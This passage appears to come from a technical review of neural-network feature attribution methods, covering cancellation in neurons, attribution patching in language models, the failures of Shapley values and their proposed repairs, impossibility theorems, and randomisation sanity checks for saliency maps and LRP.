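### Cancellation inside the network

*Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability* (Dejl, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studies inputs that cancel each other within a neuron. Its example predicts heart attack risk as $\mathrm{ReLU}(0.9x_1 - x_2)$. Here $x_1$ is 1 if the patient has chest pain, and $x_2$ is 1 if the pain gets worse with breathing and movement, which makes a cardiac cause less likely.

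For a patient with both symptoms, the ReLU receives −0.1 and outputs 0. The gradients are 0, and Integrated Gradients also gives 0 because the sum is negative all the way from the baseline to the input. Both symptoms look irrelevant under these two methods, although the model would give a risk of 0.9 to a patient with chest pain alone. Occlusion gives $x_2$ a score of −0.9 but $x_1$ a score of 0, because the output remains 0 when chest pain is removed.

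Dejl and colleagues define a conflict as a case in which one set of features counteracts another, meaning that removing the first set moves the output in one direction and then removing the second moves it back. In the example, removing $x_2$ raises the output from 0 to 0.9, and removing $x_1$ as well returns it to 0. The size of the conflict is the smaller of the two changes, here 0.9. An attribution method hides the conflict if it gives the counteracted features a total score of 0 or fails to give the two sets opposite signs.

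Their remedy is a method called Conflict-Aware Feature-wise Explanations (CAFE). It carries two totals forward through the network, one for everything that pushes a unit up and one for everything that pushes it down. At each activation function, it calculates the effect each total would have alone and the effect they have together. The user chooses a constant $c$ between 0 and 1, which sets how much of the cancelled effect enters the scores. In the heart attack example, $c=0$ gives both symptoms 0, while $c=1$ gives them 0.9 and −0.9. These still add up to 0, the difference between the network's output at the input and its output at the baseline.

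Dejl and colleagues prove that CAFE with $c=1$ and a zero baseline never underreports a conflict within a single neuron of an ordinary ReLU network. The proof does not extend to conflicts that arise only across several layers.

CAFE also keeps each feature's positive and negative scores separate. For the bump at 2.5, with $c=1$, $x$ gets a positive score of 5 and a negative score of 5, which combine to 0. The separate scores show that the network uses $x$, but the output can never change by 5, since the bump is never higher than 1.

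Dejl and colleagues first tested CAFE on synthetic data with conflicting features, where they knew what the scores should be. CAFE with $c=1$ performed best in every experiment. For real data they measured *infidelity*, the error from using the scores to predict how the output responds to sizeable changes in the input. They trained or obtained networks for seven tables, and CAFE's largest gain was on home equity credit data. For the smaller of two sizes of change, CAFE with $c=0.5$ had an infidelity of 11.89 there, against 13.81 for Integrated Gradients and 14.52 for gradient times input. On the other six tables its advantage over Integrated Gradients was 4% or less, and $c=1$ did no better than $c=0.5$ on any of the seven. By this measure, hidden conflicts did little to worsen the older methods' scores on most real tables.

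In the same paper, Dejl and colleagues report that 49% of the neurons in their ordinary networks and 30% of those in their transformers take part in conflicts. These figures probably overstate the problem, because they counted inactive neurons with non-zero inputs as conflicts. A neuron can also be inactive because all its inputs push it down, in which case the inputs don't conflict. A hidden conflict in one neuron also may not give an input an overall score of zero, since the input usually reaches the output through many other neurons.

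### A black pixel against a black baseline

The last function in the table detects dark pixels. It outputs 1 for a black pixel (value 0) and 0 for a white pixel (value 1). Such detectors can help read handwriting, where a dark gap may distinguish a 3 from an 8. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and gradient times input all give a black pixel a score of 0, because it already has its baseline value of 0. With a white baseline, Integrated Gradients and occlusion give it 1. The plain gradient, which fails in every other row, correctly gives −1, because brightening the pixel lowers the output.

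How pixels are encoded as numbers has a similar effect. In the pair of digit networks described earlier, from *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, the second is a copy of the first, except that its first-layer biases exactly cancel a shift $m$ added to the pixels. A first-layer neuron with weights $w$ and bias $b$ gets the new bias $b - w^{\top}m$. All weights and gradients stay the same.

Shifting the dark-pixel detector's input by $m=-1$ changes the value of black from 0 to −1 and turns $\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ into $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. Gradient times input for the same black pixel then changes from 0 to $(-1)\times(-1) = 1$.

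In the digit experiment, plain gradients gave identical heatmaps for both networks, while LRP did not. The researchers then replaced the uniform shift with a picture of checkered boxes and again adjusted the biases to cancel it. The boxes appeared in the Integrated Gradients heatmap for every baseline they tried, including the black one, whose heatmap the uniform shift had not changed. They also built a shift from a hand-drawn cat to make a heatmap show a picture of their choice.

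This is less alarming for anyone who knows how the data are coded. If the baseline receives the same shift as the images, the difference $x - \bar{x}$ and the gradients along the path do not change, so Integrated Gradients gives the original heatmap. A baseline of zeros fails because it represents a different picture in each coding. Knowing the coding does not solve the dark-pixel problem, because any baseline chosen to represent absence will match some of the pixels in the input, and those pixels score zero.

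### Missed components in language models

Nobody can check a large language model by hand, but researchers can measure the true effect of any one internal component and compare it with the score. A component might be a single neuron or an *attention head*, which carries information from earlier words to later ones. Researchers measure its effect with *activation patching*, which is occlusion with another prompt as the baseline. They run the model on one prompt, replace the component's activation with the value it takes on a second prompt, and record the change in the output.

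Activation patching needs a separate run for every component. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, calculate that a prompt of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words) produces 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. *Attribution patching* estimates all the effects with two forward passes and one backward pass. If $a$ is the activation on the first prompt, $a'$ the activation on the second and $L$ the measure of the output, the estimate is

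$$(a' - a)\cdot\frac{\partial L}{\partial a}.$$

Researchers then patch the components with the largest estimates to confirm them. This exposes components that scored too high. A component that scored too low never gets patched, so Kramár and colleagues concentrated on these false negatives. They found two main causes, saturation and cancellation.

Saturation also occurs in attention. A head computes a score for each earlier token by comparing two vectors, a query and a key, and turns the scores into weights with a softmax. When only one key changes, the token's weight is an S-shaped function of its score, flat at both ends. Suppose a score of 8 gives a weight of 0.9997, and the second prompt changes the score to −8, for a weight of 0.0003. The weight falls by 0.999, but extrapolating from the slope at 8 gives a fall of only 0.005. To correct this, Kramár and colleagues recalculate the attention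 weights exactly and use the gradient only for the rest of the model. The correction takes less compute than two extra forward passes. It accounted for most of the reduction in false negatives for attention components on a prompt about Barcelona and its country.

Cancellation arises because a component affects the output both directly and through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is 10 and the indirect effect is −9, for a total of 1. If the linear approximation estimates the indirect effect as −10, the estimated total is 0. To disrupt such cancellations, Kramár and colleagues set the gradient through one layer to zero, repeated this for each layer, and averaged the absolute values of the estimates. Among neurons, the three worst false negatives that this fixed had direct effects of 5.35, 12.2 and 0 times their total effects. The first two fit the explanation well, but the third had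 no direct effect to cancel. The method helped less when they averaged over many prompts, because this type of cancellation depends on the prompt.

They also set an upper limit on the effects that might remain undetected, by patching random subsets of the low-scoring components. The calculation assumes that the components' effects roughly add up. Redundant components violate this assumption, as the two inputs of $g$ do. The tests covered only a few sets of prompts and one model family, Pythia, with up to 12 billion parameters.

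In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) trace most of attribution patching's error to the network's response after the patched component, not to the curvature of the component itself. If the patch changes the activation by $\delta$, the largest term that attribution patching leaves out is $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^{\top}H\delta$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to the activation. They add this term as a correction, and divide its size by the size of the original estimate to get a reliability score. Scores near or above 1 mean the error may be as large as the estimate.

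One example is an attention head in GPT-2 that detects repeated words. It ranks 7th by true effect on a task with repeated names, but attribution patching underestimates its effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranks it 27th. Its reliability score of 1.32 is a sign of the problem, and the correction raises it to 12th. The miss was isolated, since attribution patching still found 19 of the 20 most important heads.

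The correction assumes a smooth network, so it can fail on a function with a kink, such as $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$. At $x=2$ the first and second derivatives are both 0, so the correction adds nothing. A version that moves from 2 to 0 in five steps recovers 0.8 of the true change of 1. In GPT-2, the five-step version reduced the average error for the top five components from 18% to 3% on the task with names, but for factual recall in Llama-3.1-8B, it reduced the error only from 53% to 49%. The remaining error is puzzling, because the estimate should approach the true effect as the steps get smaller.

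Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *EAP-GP*, argue that the straight path used by Integrated Gradients causes similar errors. For one connection in a language model, they found that the gradient was close to zero along the first and last fifths of the path. They chose a curved path that avoids such stretches, and the connections it selected reproduced the model's behaviour up to 17.7% better than those selected by earlier gradient methods. However, the output does not change along a flat stretch, so a near-zero gradient there is not an error in itself. Their formula also multiplies the average gradient on the curved path by the straight-line difference between activations, so its scores need not add up to the total change in output.

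None of these corrections can find redundant components, because they all aim to estimate activation patching, which changes one component at a time. Edin and colleagues show that attention produces this redundancy by itself. Suppose a head gives three tokens the weights 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and their values are 1, 1 and 0, so the output is 1. Suppressing the first token's score shifts its weight to the second token, and the output stays at 1. The output falls to 0 only if both scores are suppressed. If $s_j$ is the weight of token $j$, $a_j$ its score, $z$ the output and $g_j$ the derivative of $z$ with respect to $s_j$, then

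$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j} = s_j\sum_{k\neq j}s_k\,(g_j-g_k).$$

For the first token this is $0.5\times[0.5\times(1-1)+0\times(1-0)] = 0$. Edin and colleagues found such cases in every input they examined. The average ranged from 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and data, though the count also depends on thresholds they chose.

Their method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), flattens the softmax during the backward pass to approximate the effect of changing several scores together. It also changes how gradients pass through normalisation and multiplication. On a benchmark that measures how well the top-ranked connections preserve a model's behaviour, GIM averaged 2.13, against 1.56 for the best version of Integrated Gradients. The multiplication change may contribute more to this improvement than the softmax change. In a related test on word scores for yes-or-no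 questions, using Gemma-2 2B, the result fell from 0.59 to 0.53 without the softmax change and to 0.09 without the multiplication change.

Zhang and Wang found GIM worse than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. They tested how well it predicts the effect of patching one component, whereas GIM estimates the effect of changing several together. Either of the first two tokens in the example should score 0 if it is patched alone, but above 0 if several components change together. Edin and colleagues accept that the choice between these standards depends on the causal question, and that their method simply assumes a disturbance will affect all the interacting scores.

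## Theorems about Shapley values and other complete methods

Unlike activation patching, the Shapley value changes features in every combination. It gave the fewest false zeros in the table of six small functions. It is also based on axioms, one of which concerns scores of zero.

### What the dummy axiom promises

Let $v(S)$ be the average output when the features in a set $S$ keep their values from the input and all the others vary. Game theorists call $v$ the characteristic function. With $p$ features, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

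$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{|S|!\,(p-|S|-1)!}{p!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. The scores are complete because they add up to $f(x)-v(\varnothing)$, the output minus the average output.

The *dummy axiom* requires a score of 0 for any feature that never changes $v$. A feature the network doesn't use can still change $v$, depending on how the missing values are filled in. The original definition of SHAP, the best-known software for Shapley values, draws them from the data rows that match the known values. Suppose a network outputs $x_1$ and never uses $x_2$, but the two features are always equal, and are 0 or 1 with equal probability. At $(1,1)$ this conditional version gives each feature a score of 1/4, because knowing $x_2$ reveals $x_1$. The marginal version draws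 the missing values regardless of the known ones, so an unused feature always scores 0. In this example it gives $x_1$ a score of 1/2 and $x_2$ a score of 0. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) describes the marginal version as the most common implementation.

The axiom guarantees that an unused feature scores 0, but a feature the network uses can also score 0, because the positive and negative terms that the formula adds can cancel.

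Suppose a function $f$ has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and all four combinations are equally likely. Its values are $f(1,1)=1$, $f(1,0)=0$, $f(0,1)=0$ and $f(0,0)=3$. At $(1,1)$, changing either input alone lowers the output from 1 to 0.

| Inputs kept at 1 | Average output | Share of cases with output 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1/4 |
| Either one | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Fixing the first input changes the average by −1/2 if it comes first in the order and by +1/2 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0. By symmetry, the second input's Shapley value is also 0. The last column replaces the output with 1 if the output is 1 and with 0 otherwise. The changes are then 1/4 and 1/2 respectively, so each input's Shapley value is 3/8.

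### Relevant features with a score of zero

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, compared Shapley values with relevance, meaning membership of some minimal sufficient set. They looked for four kinds of failure:

1. An irrelevant feature has a non-zero score.
2. An irrelevant feature has a larger score, in absolute value, than a relevant one.
3. A relevant feature has a score of 0.
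4. One input shows the first and third failures together.

A reader looking for ignored inputs should worry most about the third. A second paper by Huang and Marques-Silva, *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, gives an example with three yes-or-no inputs in which $x_3$ works as a switch. The function returns $x_1$ if $x_3=0$ and $x_2$ if $x_3=1$. At $(1,1,1)$ it returns 1, and the minimal sufficient sets are $\{1,2\}$ and $\{2,3\}$, so all three inputs are relevant. The Shapley values are 0.125, 0.375 and 0. The calculation for the switch is short:

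| Already fixed at 1 | Average output | Average after fixing $x_3=1$ | Change | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1/3 |
| $x_1$ | 0.75 | 0.5 | −0.25 | 1/6 |
| $x_2$ | 0.75 | 1 | +0.25 | 1/6 |
| $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |

Setting the switch to 1 lowers the expected output when only $x_1=1$ is known and raises it when only $x_2=1$ is known, so the two effects cancel in the switch's Shapley value.

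The same construction works for larger functions. A switch chooses between any function of $m$ features and a copy of it that reads $m$ new features. When both halves of the input hold the same values, each set of fixed features has a mirror image with the halves swapped, for which the switch's effect on the average has the opposite sign. The terms cancel in pairs, so the switch's Shapley value is zero, although the switch is relevant whenever the output is 1. Huang and Marques-Silva use this construction and a variant of it to prove that the third failure occurs for any number of features from three up. They also prove a lower bound on the number of functions affected, but it is a tiny share of the total. For nine features, it is 65,534 out of $2^{512}$ Boolean functions.

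For small functions they could count directly. The first paper goes through all 65,536 Boolean functions of four inputs, each at all 16 points.

| Failure | Functions with at least one case |
|---|---|
| Irrelevant feature, non-zero score | 99.7% |
| Irrelevant feature above a relevant one | 61.7% |
| Relevant feature, score of 0 | 11.9% |
| First and third together | 4.0% |

These percentages make the problem look more common than it is, because a function is counted even if the problem occurs at only one of its 16 points. The paper records 43,008 cases in which a relevant feature scores 0. Even if each case fell on a different combination of function and point, they would affect only about 4% of the roughly one million combinations.

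Huang and Marques-Silva also trained decision trees on six public datasets with 6 to 10 yes-or-no features, and converted them to circuits that allow Shapley values to be computed exactly. Across 3,200 inputs, they found no relevant feature with a score of exactly 0. But sometimes a relevant feature had one of the two lowest scores while an irrelevant feature scored higher. This happened for 59% of inputs in the mux6 dataset and for none in another dataset.

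In practice, people rarely have exact Shapley values. On the same 3,200 inputs, the SHAP software ranked the features in the same order as the exact values only 3.5% of the time.

### Low scores for the features that decide

A score can be misleadingly low without being zero. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) describes a decision tree that returns 1 if $x_1=0$ and exactly one of $x_2$, $x_3$ and $x_4$ is 1. At $(0,0,0,0)$ it returns 0. Changing any one of the last three inputs changes the output to 1. $x_1$ is irrelevant, because the output is 0 for either value of $x_1$ when the other three inputs are 0. Yet $x_1$ has the largest score, 0.172, and the others have −0.120 each.

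The gap widens with more features. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) uses the same construction, up to relabelling, for any number of features. With ten deciding features instead of three, its formula for the averages gives the irrelevant feature a score of 0.090 and each deciding feature −0.0095. A developer who discarded everything below a fifth of the top score would lose all ten features that can flip the prediction and keep only the irrelevant one.

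### Is relevance the right standard?

A defender of Shapley values can answer that they measure something other than relevance. In the decision tree, the output can be 1 only if $x_1=0$. Knowing that $x_1=0$ doubles the average output from 3/16 to 3/8, so a score that tracks the average output should be positive for $x_1$. Relevance depends on what can guarantee this one prediction, and the definition of the Shapley value doesn't require it to match relevance. On this view, the first two failures are mostly a disagreement about what "importance" means.

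That answer is less satisfying for the third failure. The zero for the switch is the correct average of a loss and a gain, but people who look for zeros are not usually asking about averages. Huang and Marques-Silva point out that an influential early paper on Shapley explanations, by Strumbelj and Kononenko (2010), claimed that its axioms together ensure that the scores reflect any effect a feature might have on the output. The switch example refutes that claim, but not the dummy axiom, which holds in all of these examples.

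The argument has had a mixed reception. Its authors report that NeurIPS rejected *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* in 2023 and that *Communications of the ACM* accepted an extensively revised version of *Explainability is NOT a Game*.

### Repairing the characteristic function

The critics now think the problem lies in $v$ and keep the rest of the formula. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) attributes all the reported failures to the characteristic function and lists properties that a better one should have. The smallest change, which *From SHAP Scores to Feature Importance Scores* (2024) credits to Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, replaces the output with 1 if the prediction is the same as for the input under study and 0 otherwise. This change raised the scores in the two-input example from 0 to 3/8.

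It doesn't help with a classifier whose only outputs are 0 and 1, because the switch still scores 0. The new function equals the old one if the prediction is 1, and equals 1 minus the old one if the prediction is 0, which only reverses the signs of the scores.

A worse case needs four yes-or-no inputs. Let the function return 1 if $x_1=1$ and the other three inputs are all equal, or if $x_1=0$ and the other three are not all equal. Otherwise it returns 0. Flipping $x_1$ then reverses the output at all 16 points, so the function depends on $x_1$ as much as a function can depend on any input. At $(1,1,1,1)$ the output is 1. While $x_1$ is unknown, the average output is 1/2, whatever else is fixed. Fixing $x_1=1$ changes that average by −1/4, −1/4, 0 or +1/2 when zero, one, two or three of the other inputs, respectively, are already fixed. These four cases carry equal weight, so the score of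 $x_1$ is exactly 0, with or without the repair.

A more thorough repair sets $v(S)$ to 1 if the features in $S$ are sufficient for the prediction, and to 0 if they are not. *The Explanation Game* (2025) uses such a function, modelled on voting games in which a coalition either wins or loses, and reports that functions of this kind remove all the failures found earlier. Adding a feature to a sufficient set leaves it sufficient, so a feature can never lower $v$, and its contributions cannot cancel. A score of 0 therefore means that the feature never makes an insufficient set sufficient, so it belongs to no minimal sufficient set. The switch now scores 1/6, and $x_1$ in the four-input function scores 1/4.

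Under this definition, a score of exactly 0 proves that the feature is irrelevant to the prediction, but not that it is unused, as the logical AND example showed. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* acknowledges that its characteristic functions are at least as hard to compute as the old ones, as Huang and Marques-Silva had predicted. For the circuits in their experiments, exact Shapley values take polynomial time, but deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. So unless P = NP, no score that is 0 for exactly the irrelevant features can be fast to compute on all such circuits.

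If the repaired score is estimated by sampling orders, a relevant feature can again score 0. With 20 features, a relevant feature can complete a sufficient set in as few as one order in 1.8 million, so its estimated score from a sample of 10,000 orders would almost certainly be 0.

### Any behaviour fits a score of zero

The examples so far concern one method and hand-made functions. Bilodeau and colleagues prove a result that covers a class of methods, including Integrated Gradients and the marginal Shapley value. They were responding to published uses of low scores, such as an analysis of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values close to zero to indicate "eligibility criteria that had no effect on the hazard ratio" for survival.

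The theorem assumes two properties of the method. Completeness now refers to a baseline that may be a whole distribution $\mu$ of inputs, so the scores add up to $f(x)$ minus the average of $f$ over $\mu$. Linearity requires that if the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's score depends only on its own function. For such a sum the two properties leave no freedom at all:

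$$\phi_j=f_j(x_j)-\mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}\,f_j(X_j).$$

A score of 0 then means that $f_j$ has the same value at the input as it has on average over the baseline. It puts no limit on how $f_j$ behaves anywhere else, including right next to the input. Three tiny networks with one feature, the input $x=1$ and a baseline of 0 show how much this leaves open:

| Network | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Slope at 1 | Score |
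|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $1-0.25x+1.25\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.8)$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $1+0.25x-1.25\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.8)$ | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The first network does not use $x$. Near the input, the second network's output rises as $x$ increases, and the third's falls. Every complete method gives $x$ a score of 0 in all three networks.

The general proof works the same way. For any behaviour of the output while feature $j$ stays within some distance $\delta$ of its present value, and for any score, we can construct a function that has both. Outside that interval, the function continues as a straight line, with its slope set so that the baseline average yields the chosen score. Some of the baseline must lie outside the interval, or the slope would not affect the average. The class of networks must also be rich enough to contain the function, as ReLU networks of moderate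 size are. The construction works for several features at once, so an entire heatmap can consist of zeros while the network responds steeply to every pixel. Such a heatmap implies only that the output equals its baseline average.

A high score doesn't prove local sensitivity either, because a network whose output is constant around the input can receive any score.

Earlier results showed similar limits in narrower cases. Bilodeau and colleagues mention one by Fokkema and colleagues about inputs close to the decision boundary, and one by Han and colleagues showing that a perturbation-based explanation must fail to match the network in some neighbourhood. The new theorem applies at any input and in the specific neighbourhood the user asks about.

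### What "no better than random guessing" means

Bilodeau and colleagues state their main theorem in the language of statistical tests. A user sees the scores for one input and has to decide whether the output is insensitive to a feature nearby (the null hypothesis) or changes in some particular way. The user's rule $h$ turns the scores into a probability of answering "it changes". Its specificity is the lowest probability of a correct answer over all networks that are insensitive, and its sensitivity is the lowest probability of a correct answer over all networks that change in that way. The theorem says that

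$$\text{specificity}+\text{sensitivity}\le 1.$$

Someone who ignores the scores and tosses a coin achieves exactly 1.

The proof compares two networks, one of each kind, for which all the scores in question are 0. Because the scores are identical, the rule answers "it changes" with the same probability $h(0)$ for both. It is right about the insensitive network with probability $1-h(0)$ and about the other with probability $h(0)$, and these add up to 1. The popular rule "a score of zero means no effect" has $h(0)=0$, so it is always right about the first network in the table and always wrong about the second.

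Because the theorem concerns the lowest probability over all networks, it shows only that the scores alone cannot support a guarantee that holds for every network in the class. It does not imply that the rule is wrong half the time on the networks people train.

The theorem also assumes that the user has only one baseline. If the baseline moves from 0 to 0.5, the three networks in the table score 0, 0.125 and −0.125, and the user can tell them apart. With one feature, though, each score is the difference between two outputs, so trying more baselines is equivalent to running the network at more points.

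The theorem does not apply to the plain gradient, because the gradient is not complete. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for small enough changes to the input, the gradient always distinguishes sensitive from insensitive networks, and in the table it gives 0, 1 and −1. For larger changes, it can fail because of saturation.

### Tests on trained networks

The theorem cannot rule out that training favours networks for which the scores work. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of five tables (including wine, credit and abalone data) and three image collections. For 20 examples per network, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded how much the output changed. They tested whether the absolute size of the score could identify the features to which the output was most sensitive, defined as those whose variation was above the 80th percentile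 of the variation measured on 100 other examples. They also tested whether the score could predict if raising or lowering a feature gives the higher output.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. Integrated Gradients generally did worse with a baseline of zeros than with a baseline of minimum values. The gradient and two other local methods did much better than chance on some tabular datasets, but every method was close to chance on images.

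This evidence is only suggestive about low scores, because the test separated strong local effects from a combined group of moderate and weak ones, not features with an effect from features with none. In the image tests, each feature was a single pixel, whose influence is tiny anyway, and the SHAP scores came from blocking out groups of pixels. The test also favours local methods because it covers only changes of up to 10%, although the researchers report similar results for ranges between 1% and 50%. Still, a small SHAP value was poor evidence of a small local effect in these networks, though the curves do not show how often a feature with a score near zero had a large effect.

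### Running the network again

If the question is whether the output changes when a feature changes, one can change the feature and look. Bilodeau and colleagues prove how well this works when the output cannot change faster than some known rate $L$. Suppose the feature may move by up to $\delta$, and a change of at least $\varepsilon$ in the output counts as an effect. The user runs the network at $n$ random values of the feature. This never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real effect with probability at least

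$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^{n}.$$

With $L=1$, $\delta=0.05$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, five runs give 92%. The impossibility theorem still holds for networks that satisfy the limit on the rate of change, so that limit does not explain the difference.

The number of runs needed rises steeply when features may act together. For ten features with the same numbers, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that a detection rate above 90% takes about 20,000 runs. At the same rate of growth, 20 features would need around 200 million. Large networks can also be far more sensitive than $L=1$ allows, and users seldom know $L$. For a single feature with $L=100$, the formula gives 575 runs instead of five.

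A negative result from this procedure means that moving the feature within a stated range, with everything else held fixed, very probably does not change the output by more than a stated amount. This is a limited form of "without effect alone", with an error rate that no complete and linear score can provide.

### From the worst case to a typical network

One counterexample is enough to disprove a guarantee. Bilodeau and colleagues stress that there are uncountably many such networks and that they are simple, but neither fact shows how often training produces one. Their only theoretical result about averages concerns the functions $ax^n-x$ at $x=1$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution. If the baseline values average zero (the proof uses this) and their $n$-th powers average between 1/2 and 1, the score and the slope have opposite signs for more than a quarter of these functions. That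 is a high error rate for such simple functions, though the result is about the signs of scores rather than scores of zero.

Exact zeros from cancellation are probably rare in trained networks with continuous outputs, because the terms have to balance perfectly. No such case appeared in the 3,200 inputs from trained decision trees, which is consistent with this, although those models were very small. Near-zeros require much less precise balance, and a user who views sampled estimates on a colour scale can't distinguish them from exact zeros.

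Some inferences that the theorem rules out in general can become valid if we know more about the network. Suppose a lender builds a credit model so that raising the income never lowers the output. For a Shapley value with a single baseline, the terms for income then never have opposite signs, so they sum to 0 only if each of them is 0. An exact zero therefore proves that switching between the applicant's income and the baseline income doesn't change the output, whichever of the other features are at their baseline values. Under the same assumption, a zero from Integrated Gradients shows only that income has no effect along the straight path, as the earlier example of $\min(x_1,x_2)$ illustrates.

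## Tests that randomise the network

If a heatmap describes what a trained network does, it should change when someone destroys what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the weights of the last layer with random numbers and redrew the heatmap for the same picture. Then they randomised the layer below as well, and continued until no trained weights remained. In a variant, they randomised only one layer.

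They also randomised the training data by shuffling the image labels, then trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network does no better than chance on new images. If its heatmaps look like those of a properly trained network, the heatmaps cannot explain how the images relate to the correct labels.

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed these tests because their maps changed. Guided backpropagation failed. It computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU on the way back. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a filter that uses no trained network.

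Integrated Gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. A bird's outline remained visible in their maps after several blocks of layers had random weights. The ranking of pixels by absolute score also stayed similar, but the ranking by signed score almost immediately lost all resemblance to the original. Both methods give a black pixel a score of 0 against a black baseline, so on handwritten digits, which have a black background, most of the zeros remain however the weights are randomised.

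### Two networks with one map

Suppose two train classifiers have the same early layers, which detect locomotives and tracks separately. The last layer uses only the locomotive signal in the first network and only the track signal in the second. An attribution method that is insensitive to the last layer gives the locomotive the same score in both. If that score is low, it is right for the second network but wrong for the first, so the heatmap can't show whether a network ignored the locomotive.

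When a trained network and its randomised copy produce matching attribution maps, the low scores in the trained network's map are not evidence of what its later layers ignore.

### How the z+ rule loses the later layers

In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) tested eight families of methods that replace the gradient with a modified backward rule, including LRP, guided backpropagation and Deep Taylor Decomposition. Randomising the network's later layers had little effect on the attributions from these methods, except for DeepLIFT and the epsilon rule, which the researchers count as a gradient method.

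For the z+ rule, they could prove why. At each layer, the rule multiplies the relevance by a matrix whose entries are the shares $z^{+}_{ij}/\sum_k z^{+}_{kj}$. These shares are never negative, and each column adds up to 1. Suppose a network has two units in every layer, and every layer has the matrix

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0.6 & 0.3\\ 0.4 & 0.7\end{pmatrix}.$$

If the output relevance is 1, the map for class 1 is the first column of the product of all the matrices, and the map for class 2 is the second column.

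| Number of layers | Map for class 1 | Map for class 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.600, 0.400) | (0.300, 0.700) |
| 2 | (0.480, 0.520) | (0.390, 0.610) |
| 3 | (0.444, 0.556) | (0.417, 0.583) |
| 6 | (0.429, 0.571) | (0.428, 0.572) |

With one layer, the two classes rank the inputs in opposite orders, but with six layers their attribution maps are almost identical. Each further matrix multiplication replaces the columns with weighted averages of the existing columns, so the columns can only move closer together. In the six-layer network, replacing the top matrix with any other that the z+ rule can produce leaves the first score between 0.428 and 0.430.

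In the limit, the product has rank 1, meaning that all its columns point in the same direction. It can then be written as $C=c\,\gamma^{\top}$, and for any relevance vector $v$ from the later layers,

$$Cv = c\,(\gamma^{\top}v).$$

The later layers affect only the number $\gamma^{\top}v$, which scales the whole map. Normalising the heatmap removes that scale, so randomising those layers can at most flip the map's sign. Sixt and colleagues saw some maps flip after they randomised the last layer.

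The theorem covers infinite products of non-negative matrices that approach a limit, provided the limit has no zero column and no two perpendicular columns. Real networks have finitely many layers, and convolutions slow convergence because each unit receives input from only a small neighbourhood. Experiments are therefore needed to show how far the maps converge in practice.

### Cats, dogs and DeepLIFT

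Sixt and colleagues used 200 validation images and three networks: VGG-16, the deeper ResNet-50 and a small six-layer network. They fed random relevance vectors into the last layer, propagated them backwards, and measured the cosine similarity between the resulting vectors. A cosine similarity of 1 means that two vectors point the same way. The similarity was at least 0.99 for nearly all the modified rules. For the z+ rule, the median was above 0.999999 even in the six-layer network.

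Sixt and colleagues also used the z+ rule on VGG-16 to make heatmaps of one photograph for two classes, Persian cat and King Charles spaniel. After they scaled both maps to the range from 0 to 1, the L1 norm of the difference (the sum of absolute differences) was 0.000371. A region with a low score for "cat" therefore had practically the same low score for "dog". They suggest that few people noticed because pictures in the standard image collections usually show one object, and because it is easy to blame the network for a strange heatmap.

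Contrastive LRP, described earlier, subtracts two such maps. This makes the small remaining difference visible, but according to Sixt and colleagues it does not restore the information lost as relevance passes back through the layers. A popular compromise uses the epsilon rule in the final, fully connected layers and a rule that favours positive contributions in the convolutional layers. This made the maps respond to randomisation on VGG-16, but mainly by brightening or dimming whole areas. On ResNet-50 the maps still converged.

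DeepLIFT avoids the problem because it mixes positive and negative relevance. At each layer, negative weights turn negative relevance from above into positive relevance below, and vice versa. When Sixt and colleagues removed this mixing, DeepLIFT's maps converged too, as their theory predicts.

The effect of negative entries is easy to see in a small example. Replace $A$ with

$$B=\begin{pmatrix}1.5 & -0.5\\ -0.5 & 1.5\end{pmatrix},$$

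whose columns also add up to 1. After two layers the maps are $(2.5,-1.5)$ and $(-1.5,2.5)$, and after six they are $(32.5,-31.5)$ and $(-31.5,32.5)$. The classes remain distinct, but the scores are now far larger than the output they divide up, and a small change in the relevance at the top would change them a lot.

### The freedom in Deep Taylor Decomposition

Defenders of LRP often cite Deep Taylor Decomposition as its theoretical foundation. This theory applies the Taylor approximation described earlier to one layer at a time, multiplying the derivative at a chosen *root point* $\tilde a$ by the difference $a_i-\tilde a_i$. It then distributes the resulting relevance over the next layer down in the same way.

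Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, prove that the decomposition takes a form similar to gradient times input if its root points stay constant near the layer's input. If the root points may vary with that input, the theory can justify any explanation.

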